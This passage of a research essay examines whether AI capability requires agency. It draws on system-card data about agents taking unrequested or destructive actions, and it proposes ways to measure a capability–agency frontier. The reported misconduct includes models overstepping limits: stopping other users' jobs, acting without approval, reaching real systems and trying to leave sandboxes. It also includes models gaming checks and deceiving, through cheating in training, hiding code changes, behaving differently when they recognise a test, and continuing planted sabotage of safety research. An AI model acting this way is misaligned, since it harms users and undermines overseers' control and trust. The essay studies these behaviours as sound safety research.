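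Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a third test, in which the task is impossible. For example, the user asks the model to label a GitHub issue that does not exist. The model should report the problem, but an over-eager one might create a new issue and label that. Opus 4.8 was over-eager less often than every earlier Claude model, whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged such initiative.

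The table adds results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos is Anthropic's most capable class of model, followed by Opus and then Sonnet. Fable is the same model as Mythos with more safeguards. A sandbox is a closed-off computer for testing.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on the simulated company job | Opus 4.5: 25.0% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% | Lower |
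| Destructive step in a resumed session | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: 18–25% | Lower |
| Continuing sabotage that testers had begun | Opus 4.6: 3% | Mythos Preview: 7% | Higher |
| Over-eagerness on impossible tasks | All earlier Claude models | Opus 4.8 | Lower |
| Successful cheating in training on coding tasks | Opus 4.6 to Fable 5: 0.12–0.44% | Mythos 5.1: about 0.06% | Lower |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Lower |
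| Acting without required human approval | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Slightly higher |
| Trying to reach outside the sandbox | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Much lower |

In the sabotage test, outside testers edited the model's own record to show it taking the first steps to undermine safety research, then checked whether it continued. Mythos Preview continued more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8, which came later but is less capable than Mythos Preview, continued only 1% of the time.

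Anthropic's overall scores for unwanted behaviour have also improved unevenly. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, but behaved worse overall than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Mythos 5 scored slightly worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives it the best score up to July. The more capable Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse in September, partly because the overall score also counts helping users to do harm.

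Capability rose a lot over this period, while unrequested action mostly fell. This shows that the two don't always rise together, but the figures all come from one company, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### Training can push the rate either way

Some of the improvement came from changes to training, which Anthropic made several times after its staff saw early versions of Mythos Preview take reckless actions. Nearly all of the serious incidents involved those early versions. Anthropic thinks greater capability also helped, because a more capable model has better judgement about which actions are acceptable.

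Training can also have the opposite effect. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, but found that this had contributed to dishonesty and other unwanted behaviour, so it left this training out of Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, Opus 4.8 showed no clear cases of the bad conduct that testers had seen in earlier models, but it also made less money, fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. At least with these training methods, reducing unwanted initiative also reduced some capability. Anthropic is trying to recover the business skill without the dishonesty, so this trade-off may be temporary.

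In another example, some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks opened on a login page but supplied no password, so the training rewarded guessing. Anthropic then tested its current models on tasks without this fault in their training history, and every model tried to guess a password every time. An audit found that about half of the computer-use training tasks either rewarded improper shortcuts or left room for them. Anthropic had checked the tasks using older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the shortcuts. A more capable model can therefore find ways to act unasked that its predecessor could not, and training may reward them before anyone notices.

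### How far to trust the tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Opus 4.8 easily told Anthropic's fully simulated sessions from real ones, though it had more trouble with tests built from real coding sessions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates this awareness. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent being tested, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. The critique also points out that most of the judges come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

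The tests' coverage is a bigger weakness. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours for dangerous behaviour. The testers missed the most concerning conduct, which appeared later in real use. Anthropic lists very long tasks and teams of agents among the blind spots of its September tests, and agents increasingly work in those conditions.

Developers may also fix the behaviour they test for without removing the broader tendency. By summer 2026, Anthropic had reported substantial progress on its original tests, in which models had resorted to blackmail. But its website that summer carried case studies of models acting against a user's instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a change to code.

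### Why incident counts are not rates

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached real-world systems during safety testing, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. Both companies disclosed more incidents in October. It is tempting to conclude that newer models are more unruly, but the number of reported incidents depends on four things:

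reported incidents = uses × share of uses with enough access × rate of unrequested action × share detected

If the rate of unrequested action halved while use tripled and both access and detection doubled, there would be six times as many reported incidents (0.5 × 3 × 2 × 2).

Use, access and detection all grew in 2026. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic's staff gave the model more tools and permissions than earlier models and checked on it less often, because it had proved reliable. They then saw more incidents, even though the model was less reckless in tests. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to worse behaviour in early versions.

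Better detection can make old incidents look like new ones. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, but the company identified them only when it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July. That review first covered more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. By September, the company had scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A search that large will find incidents that nobody would have noticed a year earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new program that flags and blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen.

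It is unclear whether some incidents count as unrequested action. In the Anthropic tests in the July disclosure, models were asked to carry out attacks in a simulation, but a configuration error left it connected to the internet. The harm came partly from models doing an assigned task in the wrong place. The Mythos Preview card describes a clearer case, in which a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job and it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite a warning to be careful.

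A low rate per output can also mislead, because an agent produces many outputs during a job. Anthropic found Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and it describes the rate for Opus 5 as comparable to that of Mythos 5. If the chance were exactly 0.01% for each output, and outputs were independent, a job with ten outputs would have a 0.1% chance of at least one such action, and a job with 1,000 outputs would have a 9.5% chance. As agents take on longer jobs, users will therefore see more incidents per job even if the models' tendency per output stays the same.

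Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview took reckless actions less often than earlier models, but that the consequences tended to be more dramatic when it did. Greater skill and wider access can make a rare mistake more harmful.

### How much freedom users give agents

The best public data on how much freedom AI agents are given come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stretch of work was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

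This increase was smooth across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, the figure should have jumped at each launch. Anthropic suggests that frequent users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product steadily improved. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, then rebounded when Opus 4.6 came out, according to the newsletter Latent Space. So new models may have some effect, even though the autumn rise did not depend on them.

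The figure fell in January, when the user base doubled, and the new users could have lowered it even if no existing user changed their habits. Suppose experts account for 1% of all stretches of work, a tenth of their stretches last longer than 45 minutes, and no one else's do. Then one stretch in a thousand lasts longer than 45 minutes. If enough beginners join to halve the experts' share, the proportion drops to one in two thousand, and the figure falls.

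#### Approvals and interruptions

People with fewer than 50 sessions used Claude Code's automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

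That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is partly between different people. The data cover users who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the agent several times a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to hand over control from the start. Following the same users over time would show how much their habits changed.

People also supervise difficult work less closely. When customers built their own agents on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains it to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the freedom an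 agent exercises depends on its training as well as on its user.

Most of these actions were still low-risk. Anthropic estimates that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude made these classifications and tended to label actions as having human involvement when they had none, so actual supervision is probably lower.

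A later Anthropic study, covering use up to April 2026, reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That shows how heavily they rely on the agent, but not how much they let it do unsupervised.

#### Are users holding models back?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In one comparison, it sets Opus 4.5's time horizon of roughly five hours against 42 minutes, a length that one stretch of work in a thousand exceeded. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures measure different things, because the time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. An agent six times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 50 minutes, which would leave almost no gap.

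The smooth rise in autumn is better evidence, because if users extended the longest runs without new models, the existing models must already have been able to work for longer than users had let them. There is some further support from Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the models also improved in those months, so ability and freedom may have grown together.

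### Differences between products

Claude Code is one product for one kind of work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, mostly from public information, and graded their autonomy from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only observes. It placed chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5, where users have little chance to intervene during a task.

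Business agents were at level 1 or 2 during design and at levels 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them. The level can rise without a new model, because the change requires only a decision to let the agent run.

The AI Agent Index reports that autonomy is rising as more agents come out. Of its 30 agents, 24 were launched or given major new agent features in 2024 and 2025. Part of that rise comes from the mix of products on sale, since more browser agents raise the average even if no existing agent changes. The autonomy grades also describe what each product permits, and most of the companies did not respond when asked to check their entries.

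### Trust or commercial pressure?

Trust has clearer support in the data. Users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, and Anthropic's staff supervised Mythos Preview less because it seemed reliable. If a model rarely fails but causes more damage when it does, trust can reduce supervision faster than risk falls.

Commercial pressure is harder to measure. The rush of agent launches could come from companies competing to sell automation, as Gwern's argument for agents over tools predicts, or simply from customers wanting agents. Companies also make it easier for users to grant agents more freedom. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, uses an AI classifier to decide which actions may go ahead, so the user need not approve each one. Nobody has published an experiment that varies such a feature while keeping the model and the users the same, so we cannot tell from the data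 how much of the rise comes from trust and how much from product design.

Anthropic has sometimes chosen caution despite commercial pressure. It dropped the business training from Opus 4.8 even though this made the model worse at business. Because Mythos Preview was so capable, Anthropic tested the first usable version for a day before letting it do agent work, a precaution it had not taken with earlier models. It also halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day it found the summer incidents.

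### What this means for forecasts

Granted autonomy is a poor proxy for capability and for the other kinds of agency. In early January 2026, the longest runs in Claude Code were doubling in length roughly every four months, close to the pace of METR's time horizons at the time. Within weeks the figure was falling, although the models had not become any less able. Extrapolating the rise would have mistaken a change in how people used the product for a trend in AI progress. The lengths of the jobs that staff at OpenAI and Google give their agents are a similarly weak measure, because they depend on what people choose to hand over.

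Close supervision doesn't show that models are limited, because users may not be letting them use all the abilities they have. If so, a new default setting or an easier way to check the work could let models use those abilities within days, much faster than a developer could train a new model. A forecast of how much agents will do therefore needs separate estimates of what models can do, how often they overstep and how much freedom people will give them. Of the three, freedom can increase or decrease most abruptly.

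## How would a capability–agency frontier be defined and measured?

The trends so far come from models that companies chose to release, so they can't show how little agency a very capable system could have. *The Strong Tools Hypothesis*, a web page from the Delegation Risk project, describes two shapes the frontier could take. In the optimistic scenario, the frontier has a flat region where capability rises and agency stays low. In the pessimistic one, agency rises linearly with capability, so high capability requires high agency. The page treats the choice between them as an open empirical question.

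According to *About This Site*, the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen wrote most of the project's documentation over a few days, with substantial help from Claude. The site is undated but probably no older than late 2023, because it credits work on AI control by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Gooen describes the formulas and numbers as "illustrative, not validated".

### Gooen's scores for agency and power

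*Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority*, another page of the project, defines a system's agency score as the best fit that any simple utility function achieves:

agency(S) = max over simple U of Fit(U, behaviour of S)

The fit could be measured by the share of the system's actions that "it maximises U" predicts correctly, by how much that phrase shortens a description of its behaviour, or by how stable the best-fitting U is over time. Of the five senses of agency, fit is closest to coherence.

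The power score is the average, over many possible goals, of how well the system could achieve each one. Gooen assigned scores to a range of systems in *Worked Examples* and *Case Studies*:

| System | Power (0–100) | Agency (0–1) | Power × agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| AlphaFold | 45 | 0.15 | 6.75 |
| Self-driving cars | 25 | 0.40 | 10.0 |
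| GPT-4 without a scaffold | 35 | 0.35 | 12.25 |
| Imaginary autonomous agent | 65 | 0.90 | 58.5 |

Gooen's scores are guesses, and some of them don't follow from the definitions. The aim of giving correct answers explains everything a calculator does, so the formula should give it an agency score of 1. Gooen gives it 0.05 because it doesn't optimise anything, which is sensible but relies on a different definition. AlphaGo gets a power score of 3 because it can only play Go, yet AlphaFold, which can only predict the shapes of proteins, gets 45. Averaging over many goals should put the two programs close together, which would remove the best example of a powerful system with little agency.

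*The Strong Tools Hypothesis* also plots four systems by capability and agency: web search at (0.2, 0.1), GPT-3 at (0.4, 0.3), Claude at (0.6, 0.5) and agents built on GPT-4 at (0.8, 0.7). Gooen chose these points, so the fact that they lie exactly on the line agency = capability − 0.1 does not support the pessimistic scenario. A table on the same page rates the power of Google Search as "very high". Moving search from 0.2 to 0.9 in capability would make it the most capable of the four systems and still the least agentic. The lower figure fits the definition of power better, since a search engine can only find things.

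### Keeping agency out of capability

Gooen combines the two scores by multiplying them:

capability = power × agency

Under this formula, a system with no agency has zero capability, no matter what tasks it can do. Since power cannot exceed 100, a capability of 50 requires an agency score of at least 0.5, and a capability of 80 requires at least 0.8. These minimums form the straight line of the pessimistic scenario, but they follow from multiplying power by agency and would hold whatever AI systems were like. The formula also rules out by definition the optimistic scenario, in which capability is high and agency is near zero.

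The formula also ranks systems oddly. It rates AlphaFold as less capable than a self-driving car, although AlphaFold has nearly twice the power. Another of Gooen's examples compares a research assistant built as a chain of narrow components with a single autonomous agent. The chain has 80% of the agent's power (40 against 50), but the formula gives it only 23% of the agent's capability (8 against 35).

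Gooen's second formula for capability is a weighted sum of power, agency and their product. It allows a system with no agency to have some capability, but a system's score still rises when it becomes more agentic without being able to do anything new. The horizontal axis should therefore show power alone, as a sketch in *Worked Examples* already does. Gooen's definition of power includes money and influence, but the axis should measure only the difficulty and variety of the tasks a system can do well.

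### Defining the frontier

For each level of capability c, the frontier is

a*(c) = the lowest agency of any system with capability of at least c that people could build at a given date and on a given budget

Gooen's framework contains a similar idea, a minimum agency for each task, but does not say how to find it.

By definition, the frontier cannot fall as capability rises. Every system with a capability of at least 60 also has a capability of at least 50, so the least agentic system that reaches 60 also counts at 50, and a*(50) cannot be higher than a*(60). Supporting the pessimistic view therefore requires evidence that the frontier strictly rises.

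At a later date or with a larger budget, people could still build every system they could build before, and possibly others, so at any fixed capability the frontier can only stay where it is or drop. It could drop while the trend line climbs if engineers learned to build better tools but companies mostly sold agents.

A single working system gives an upper bound on the frontier. If a system has a capability of 60 and an agency of 10, then a*(c) is at most 10 for every c up to 60. Released models cannot establish a lower bound, however many there are, because an untried design might have less agency at the same capability.

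### A worked example

Suppose five released models have these scores for capability and agency: (20, 5), (35, 30), (50, 45), (65, 60) and (80, 78). The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1.17, so each extra point of capability goes with slightly more than one extra point of agency. Someone who knew only these models would estimate a frontier that passes through all five points, and might well conclude that high capability requires high agency.

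Now suppose that two teams set out to build capable systems with as little agency as possible, and their tools score (60, 10) and (78, 12). The estimated frontier changes completely:

| Capability required | Lowest known agency | System that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 5 | Released model (20, 5) |
| Above 20, up to 60 | 10 | Tool (60, 10) |
| Above 60, up to 78 | 12 | Tool (78, 12) |
| Above 78, up to 80 | 78 | Released model (80, 78) |
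| Above 80 | Unknown | None |

The trend among released models is unchanged. Adding the two tools to the regression lowers its slope to 0.61, but the slope depends on the mix of existing systems and would change again if companies released five more agents.

At a capability of 78, the known frontier jumps from an agency of 12 to 78. There may be a real barrier there, some kind of task that only an agentic system can do. Or perhaps nobody has tried to build a tool that good, and a single new tool with a capability of 81 and an agency of 14 would remove the jump. A reader can't tell which is true from the scores alone, and would also need to know how many teams had tried to build such a tool and how much they spent.

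Economists estimate similar frontiers, such as the fewest staff a post office needs to handle a given amount of mail. A common estimator, the free disposal hull, is a staircase that never goes down, as *Partial frontiers are not quantiles* (2022) explains. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, derived confidence bands for it and applied their approach to the French postal services. The bands assume a random sample that includes some cases close to the frontier. That is reasonable for post offices, since many of them try to keep staff numbers low, but less so for AI models, because few developers try to keep agency low.

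One wrong score can also set a whole step of the staircase. If the tool at (78, 12) really had an agency of 50, the frontier would be far too low between capabilities of 60 and 78. Economists have more robust versions that allow a small share of cases to lie beyond the estimated frontier. In the example, though, ignoring the least agentic system at each capability level would raise the estimated agency to 60 as soon as capability passed 60, because it would discard the only informative case. With so few purpose-built tools, it would be better to have another team rescore each one.

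### What the shape can mean

Both axes use scores whose units are partly arbitrary. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) uses METR's time horizon to illustrate this, with figures of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If hours were units of capability, Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, Opus 4.6 added a little over one, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

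The choice of units can change the shape of the frontier. Suppose the lowest possible agency is 10 for a system with a time horizon of 6 minutes, 20 for a horizon of 1 hour, and 30 for a horizon of 10 hours. Plotted against the logarithm of the horizon, these points lie on a straight line. Plotted against hours, the frontier rises 10 points between 6 minutes and 1 hour, then looks almost flat because the next 10 points are spread over nine hours. Stretching the agency scale can also bend the line, so calling the frontier linear tells readers very little about it.

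An exactly level stretch of the frontier stays level under any such change of scale. If a* is 10 at both 6 minutes and 10 hours, a new agency scale replaces both 10s with the same new number. A new capability scale changes the distance between the ends but not the value of a* at either. Whatever the scales, a frontier that is flat between two capability levels means that people could build a system that does the harder tasks with no more agency than the easier ones need. The length of the flat stretch has no natural unit, so it is best to describe it by the tasks at each end, such as school algebra and research-level proofs.

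Measurements contain errors, so in practice "flat" means that the test found no rise in agency, and a poor test will find no rise anywhere. For example, recent models already score so close to the maximum on the blocks test of goal-directedness that trying much harder would barely raise their scores. Before reporting a flat region, researchers should check that their agency test separates systems that clearly differ, such as a chatbot and a highly persistent agent.

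All this assumes an agreed order of capability. Lewis points out that there is no correct way to weight mathematics against verbal skill, so a model that is better at proofs and worse at essays than another could rank above or below it. When the order is agreed, using ranks instead of scores loses little information. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index and their ranks. Drawing a separate frontier for each kind of task avoids most of the disagreement about weights.

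### A different frontier for each kind of agency

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates each system separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A Waymo driverless car has the same level of goal complexity as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, although the car can only drive. Averaging the four levels into one agency score would be a problem for a frontier chart. Generality is already part of capability, so the average would tend to rise with capability even if the other three levels did not.

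The frontier for *task autonomy* rises by definition if capability includes finishing long jobs alone. Whether it rises is an open question only when researchers measure capability on work that a person could also hand over in small pieces, such as a proof or a program design.

*Granted autonomy* is the reverse case. It is a design decision, as Feng and colleagues argue, so a developer can require any model, however capable, to submit its work to a person before it takes effect. For tasks that end in an answer or a draft, this frontier is flat and close to zero, though a person must spend time checking the work.

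A more capable model can reach the same result with less *goal-directedness*. In the earlier tower example, a model that could build to 18 cm but stopped at 17 cm scored 0.67 on Everitt and colleagues' ratio. A model that could build to 19 cm and also stopped at 17 cm would score 0.5. The frontier for goal-directedness therefore depends on how much ability developers can leave unused.

*Unrequested action* probably has the lowest frontier, because few tasks need steps that exceed the instructions. The exceptions are tasks with incomplete instructions. Someone who asks for a trip to Rome wants the system to choose a sensible flight without asking about each one, though whether that choice counts as requested is partly a matter of taste. *Coherence* is the hardest case, and the dispute over strong tools is mainly about it. A very capable system might need one stable aim to organise long work,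 or it might do well by serving a different aim for each user.

#### The kind of task

AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence and returns its shape, with no further steps where it could show persistence. A system that runs a laboratory for six months has to choose each experiment based on the results of the last. So the frontier could be flat for predicting protein shapes and steep for running laboratories.

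*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates autonomy from achievement in a similar way. Its six levels run from level 0, an AI that only performs the calculations people request, to level 5, one that finds important problems and pursues them without human intervention. The levels describe how much people intervene, not intelligence or scientific merit. AlphaFold does one bounded task, so it would be at level 1 at most. Yet its results have mattered far more than those of many level 3 systems, which choose and run their own experiments on a question that people have set.

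#### Who supplies the persistence

If a mathematician asks a chatbot for a proof, finds a gap, asks for a repair, and repeats this 200 times, the chatbot has shown hardly any task autonomy, because the mathematician kept the work going. This way of working is common. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives two counts of AI's contributions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One lists 57 cases without significant human involvement and 116 with it, and the other lists 61 and 132.

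An ordinary program can supply the persistence too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had language models solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, that takes more than a million steps. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps would be expected to fail after about 100. The paper therefore split the puzzle into the smallest possible subtasks, so no model had to keep track of the goal for long. It also had the models vote on each subtask and discarded answers that showed signs of trouble.

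How much agency this system has depends on where its boundary is drawn. A single model call did one step and stopped, while the whole program worked alone through a million steps. A frontier chart has to use one boundary throughout, and the natural choice is everything except the user, since that is what people would deploy. The chart should also record how much human time each task took. Otherwise the chatbot with 200 follow-up requests would appear highly capable with little agency, though its user did much of the work. A fair comparison might allow every system ten minutes of a person's time per task, then repeat the test with an hour and a day.

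### How to test it

A test would take one model and put it into versions that differ widely in how much agency they allow:

| Version | What the model may do | What decides the next step |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Reply once, without tools | There is no next step |
| Long reasoning | Think at length, then reply once | The model, but only in its thoughts |
| Fixed pipeline | Use tools in a set order | The surrounding program |
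| Supervised agent | Propose steps for a person to approve | The model and the person |
| Free agent | Use tools, keep notes and continue until it is done | The model |

The free agent differs from the one-answer version in several ways, so further versions should change one thing at a time. Tools, memory and repeated turns can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations, and testing each at three computing budgets gives 24 versions of a model. Only versions with equal budgets should be compared, since a fixed cap on computing can hold a long-running agent back and a generous one can help it. The one-answer version could use its budget to write 50 answers and submit the most common one.

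The other half of the test keeps the scaffold the same and varies the training. Researchers would give copies of one base model equal amounts of further training, rewarding one copy for finishing long jobs and another for giving single correct answers to hard questions. They would then run both copies in the same scaffold. Comparing them would show whether training for difficult answers also makes a model more persistent or more inclined to act on its own, which removing a finished model's tools can't show.

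#### Scoring the two axes separately

One team should score capability and another should score agency, using different tasks and without knowing each other's results. The capability tasks should be hard, but the agency tasks should be easy, so that a low agency score reflects the system's tendencies rather than a lack of ability.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for measuring propensities, meaning systematic tendencies in behaviour, using questions easy enough that ability should not affect the answer. A system can have too much or too little of a tendency, whereas more of an ability rarely hurts. One question offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option pays most on average, at $15. An overcautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500.

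Each question therefore has a band of suitable levels, from l to u, and the chance that a model with tendency θ answers well is

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, a sets how sharply success drops at the edges of the band, and A makes the peak equal to 1. For a band from −3 to 1 with a = 1.65, the chance of success is 100% in the middle, at −1, about 54% at the upper edge, and 4% two levels beyond that edge. The researchers estimate θ by finding the value that best fits a model's answers to many questions. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks the researchers had held back, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

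None of the four tendencies tested, which include risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, is a kind of agency, but a question about persistence would be easy to write. It could ask a model to report a block's height, with no penalty for a second measurement and a one-point deduction for each one after that. Stopping at one measurement would show too little persistence, and taking 50 would show too much.

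Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since published questions for 28 tendencies, including the need for power, the need for achievement and self-direction, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They have not yet used the questions to score any AI system, and the questions still need work. When a second AI model judged each question's band without seeing the intended one, it matched both ends exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. All the questions are multiple choice, and a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it works towards. To measure agency, researchers would do better to turn such questions into small tasks that use real tools.

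#### Which results would count

Suppose the fixed pipeline gets an agency score of 10 and the free agent gets 50. If the pipeline solved as many tasks as the agent at every level of difficulty, and both solved some very hard ones, that one pipeline would be enough to show that the frontier has a flat region extending at least to the difficulty of those tasks.

The pessimistic view predicts that the gap between the pipeline and the agent widens as tasks get harder. The pipeline might match the agent on easy tasks but trail it by 10 percentage points on moderate ones and 40 points on the hardest. A single such result would be weak evidence, because the pipeline might be badly designed. The evidence would be strong if several well-funded teams with good reason to close the gap spent years trying and failed.

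On the optimistic view, the copy trained on single answers in the training comparison would become excellent at hard questions without becoming more persistent or more inclined to act unasked. If it became as persistent as the copy trained on long jobs, without any reward for persistence, then the increase in capability would be causing an increase in agency.

The two halves could also give different results. A model might answer questions very well without tools but pursue goals persistently when given them. The frontier for systems would then be flat, because the version without tools is capable and has little agency. But its agency would stay low only as long as nobody changed the scaffold, so anyone relying on that for safety would need both results.

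### The closest existing data

No published study has run this test, but several have run parts of it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes closest to the one-answer version. It measures how long a task models can complete without writing out any reasoning (chain of thought, or "CoT"). These time horizons have doubled roughly every year, compared with every 182 days in METR's original estimate for agents. So capability can rise while task autonomy stays near zero, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every gain in capability requires more autonomy.

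The level reached this way is low. Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems without written reasoning. Its horizon as an agent on METR's software tasks was just under five hours by the figure Lewis uses, about 84 times as long. The ratio is rough because the tasks differ and Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long the mathematics problems take people. It also exaggerates the effect of removing agency, because forbidding written reasoning takes away thinking as well as acting, and Redwood attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. A much better test would use a model that reasons for an hour and then gives one answer.

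Comparisons of scaffolds are more common. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, one wrote a complete plan before using any tools, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by 6 points. Opus gained more from structure on the harder tasks than the smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

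The structured scaffolds used fewer tool calls on the harder tasks, and recovered from mistakes more often, than the scaffold that chose each step as it went. On the harder tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was most accurate and had its lowest costs when it planned everything first. This is some evidence that success does not require maximum freedom at every step, but it is weak because the scaffolds had somewhat different tools and Starace measured success, not agency. All three versions also gave the model tools and repeated turns, so none was close to a tool that answers only once.

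Coding benchmarks have the same gap. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public results on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The best and worst scaffolds for a given model typically differed by 15.6 percentage points, and the best and worst models for a given scaffold differed by 12.0. Repeat entries of the same model in the same scaffold differed by 5.4, so a good part of the spread is not noise. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

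The difference probably comes from the choice of scaffolds. The public results come from many teams over several years, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three mature scaffolds that all let the model work freely. Measuring the frontier requires comparing scaffolds like these with ones that restrict the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of SWE-bench tasks, depending on the scaffold. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose them, scored in the middle of that range, above some scaffolds that let the model choose.

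*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also shows why run length is a bad measure of agency. For the same model and scaffold, a typical failed run contained 1.6 to 2 times as much text from the model as a typical successful one, so ranking systems by run length would give the highest agency scores to those that were stuck.

Measuring the frontier would require more than one scaffold at each level of agency. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between rankings of the same models under different scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure is very uncertain. If model rankings can differ between two free agents, a difference between one free agent and one pipeline may have nothing to do with agency.

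*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) comes closest to scoring something other than success. It compared six models' safety benchmark results with and without scaffolds. Three of the scaffolds made the same four calls to the model and differed only in their instructions, which is the kind of single change a frontier test needs. According to Starace, the scaffold made little difference to safety when the question format stayed the same. However, such benchmarks don't measure persistence or initiative.

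There is less evidence on training. In one version of the SWE-agent scaffold, the success rate rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, but the two models differ in size, data and age as well as in how much agentic training they had. A clean comparison requires a developer to train two copies of a model that differ only in agentic training. The scaffold half of the test is far cheaper because Starace has released the code for the GAIA experiment, and another team could add a fixed pipeline and a separate agency score without training anything.

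## Why might high capability require agency?

Nobody has run the experiments that would trace the frontier, so the case that the frontier must rise rests on arguments about long tasks, competition between agents and tools, the side effects of training, the mathematics of consistent choice, and what an agent has to know about the world. Each argument links capability to agency in some sense, but none shows that every highly capable system must have lasting aims of its own.

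### Long tasks and persistence

In 2023, language models knew a great deal but could complete few long tasks, and they showed few signs of wanting anything. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that their trouble with long tasks and their apparent lack of wants were nearly the same fact. His reason was that plans in the real world keep running into unexpected obstacles. To finish a long task, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to the same target. If every obstacle sent it towards a new target, it would rarely reach its original one.

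Soares calls this steady return to a target "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, and makes no claim about feelings or inner states. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

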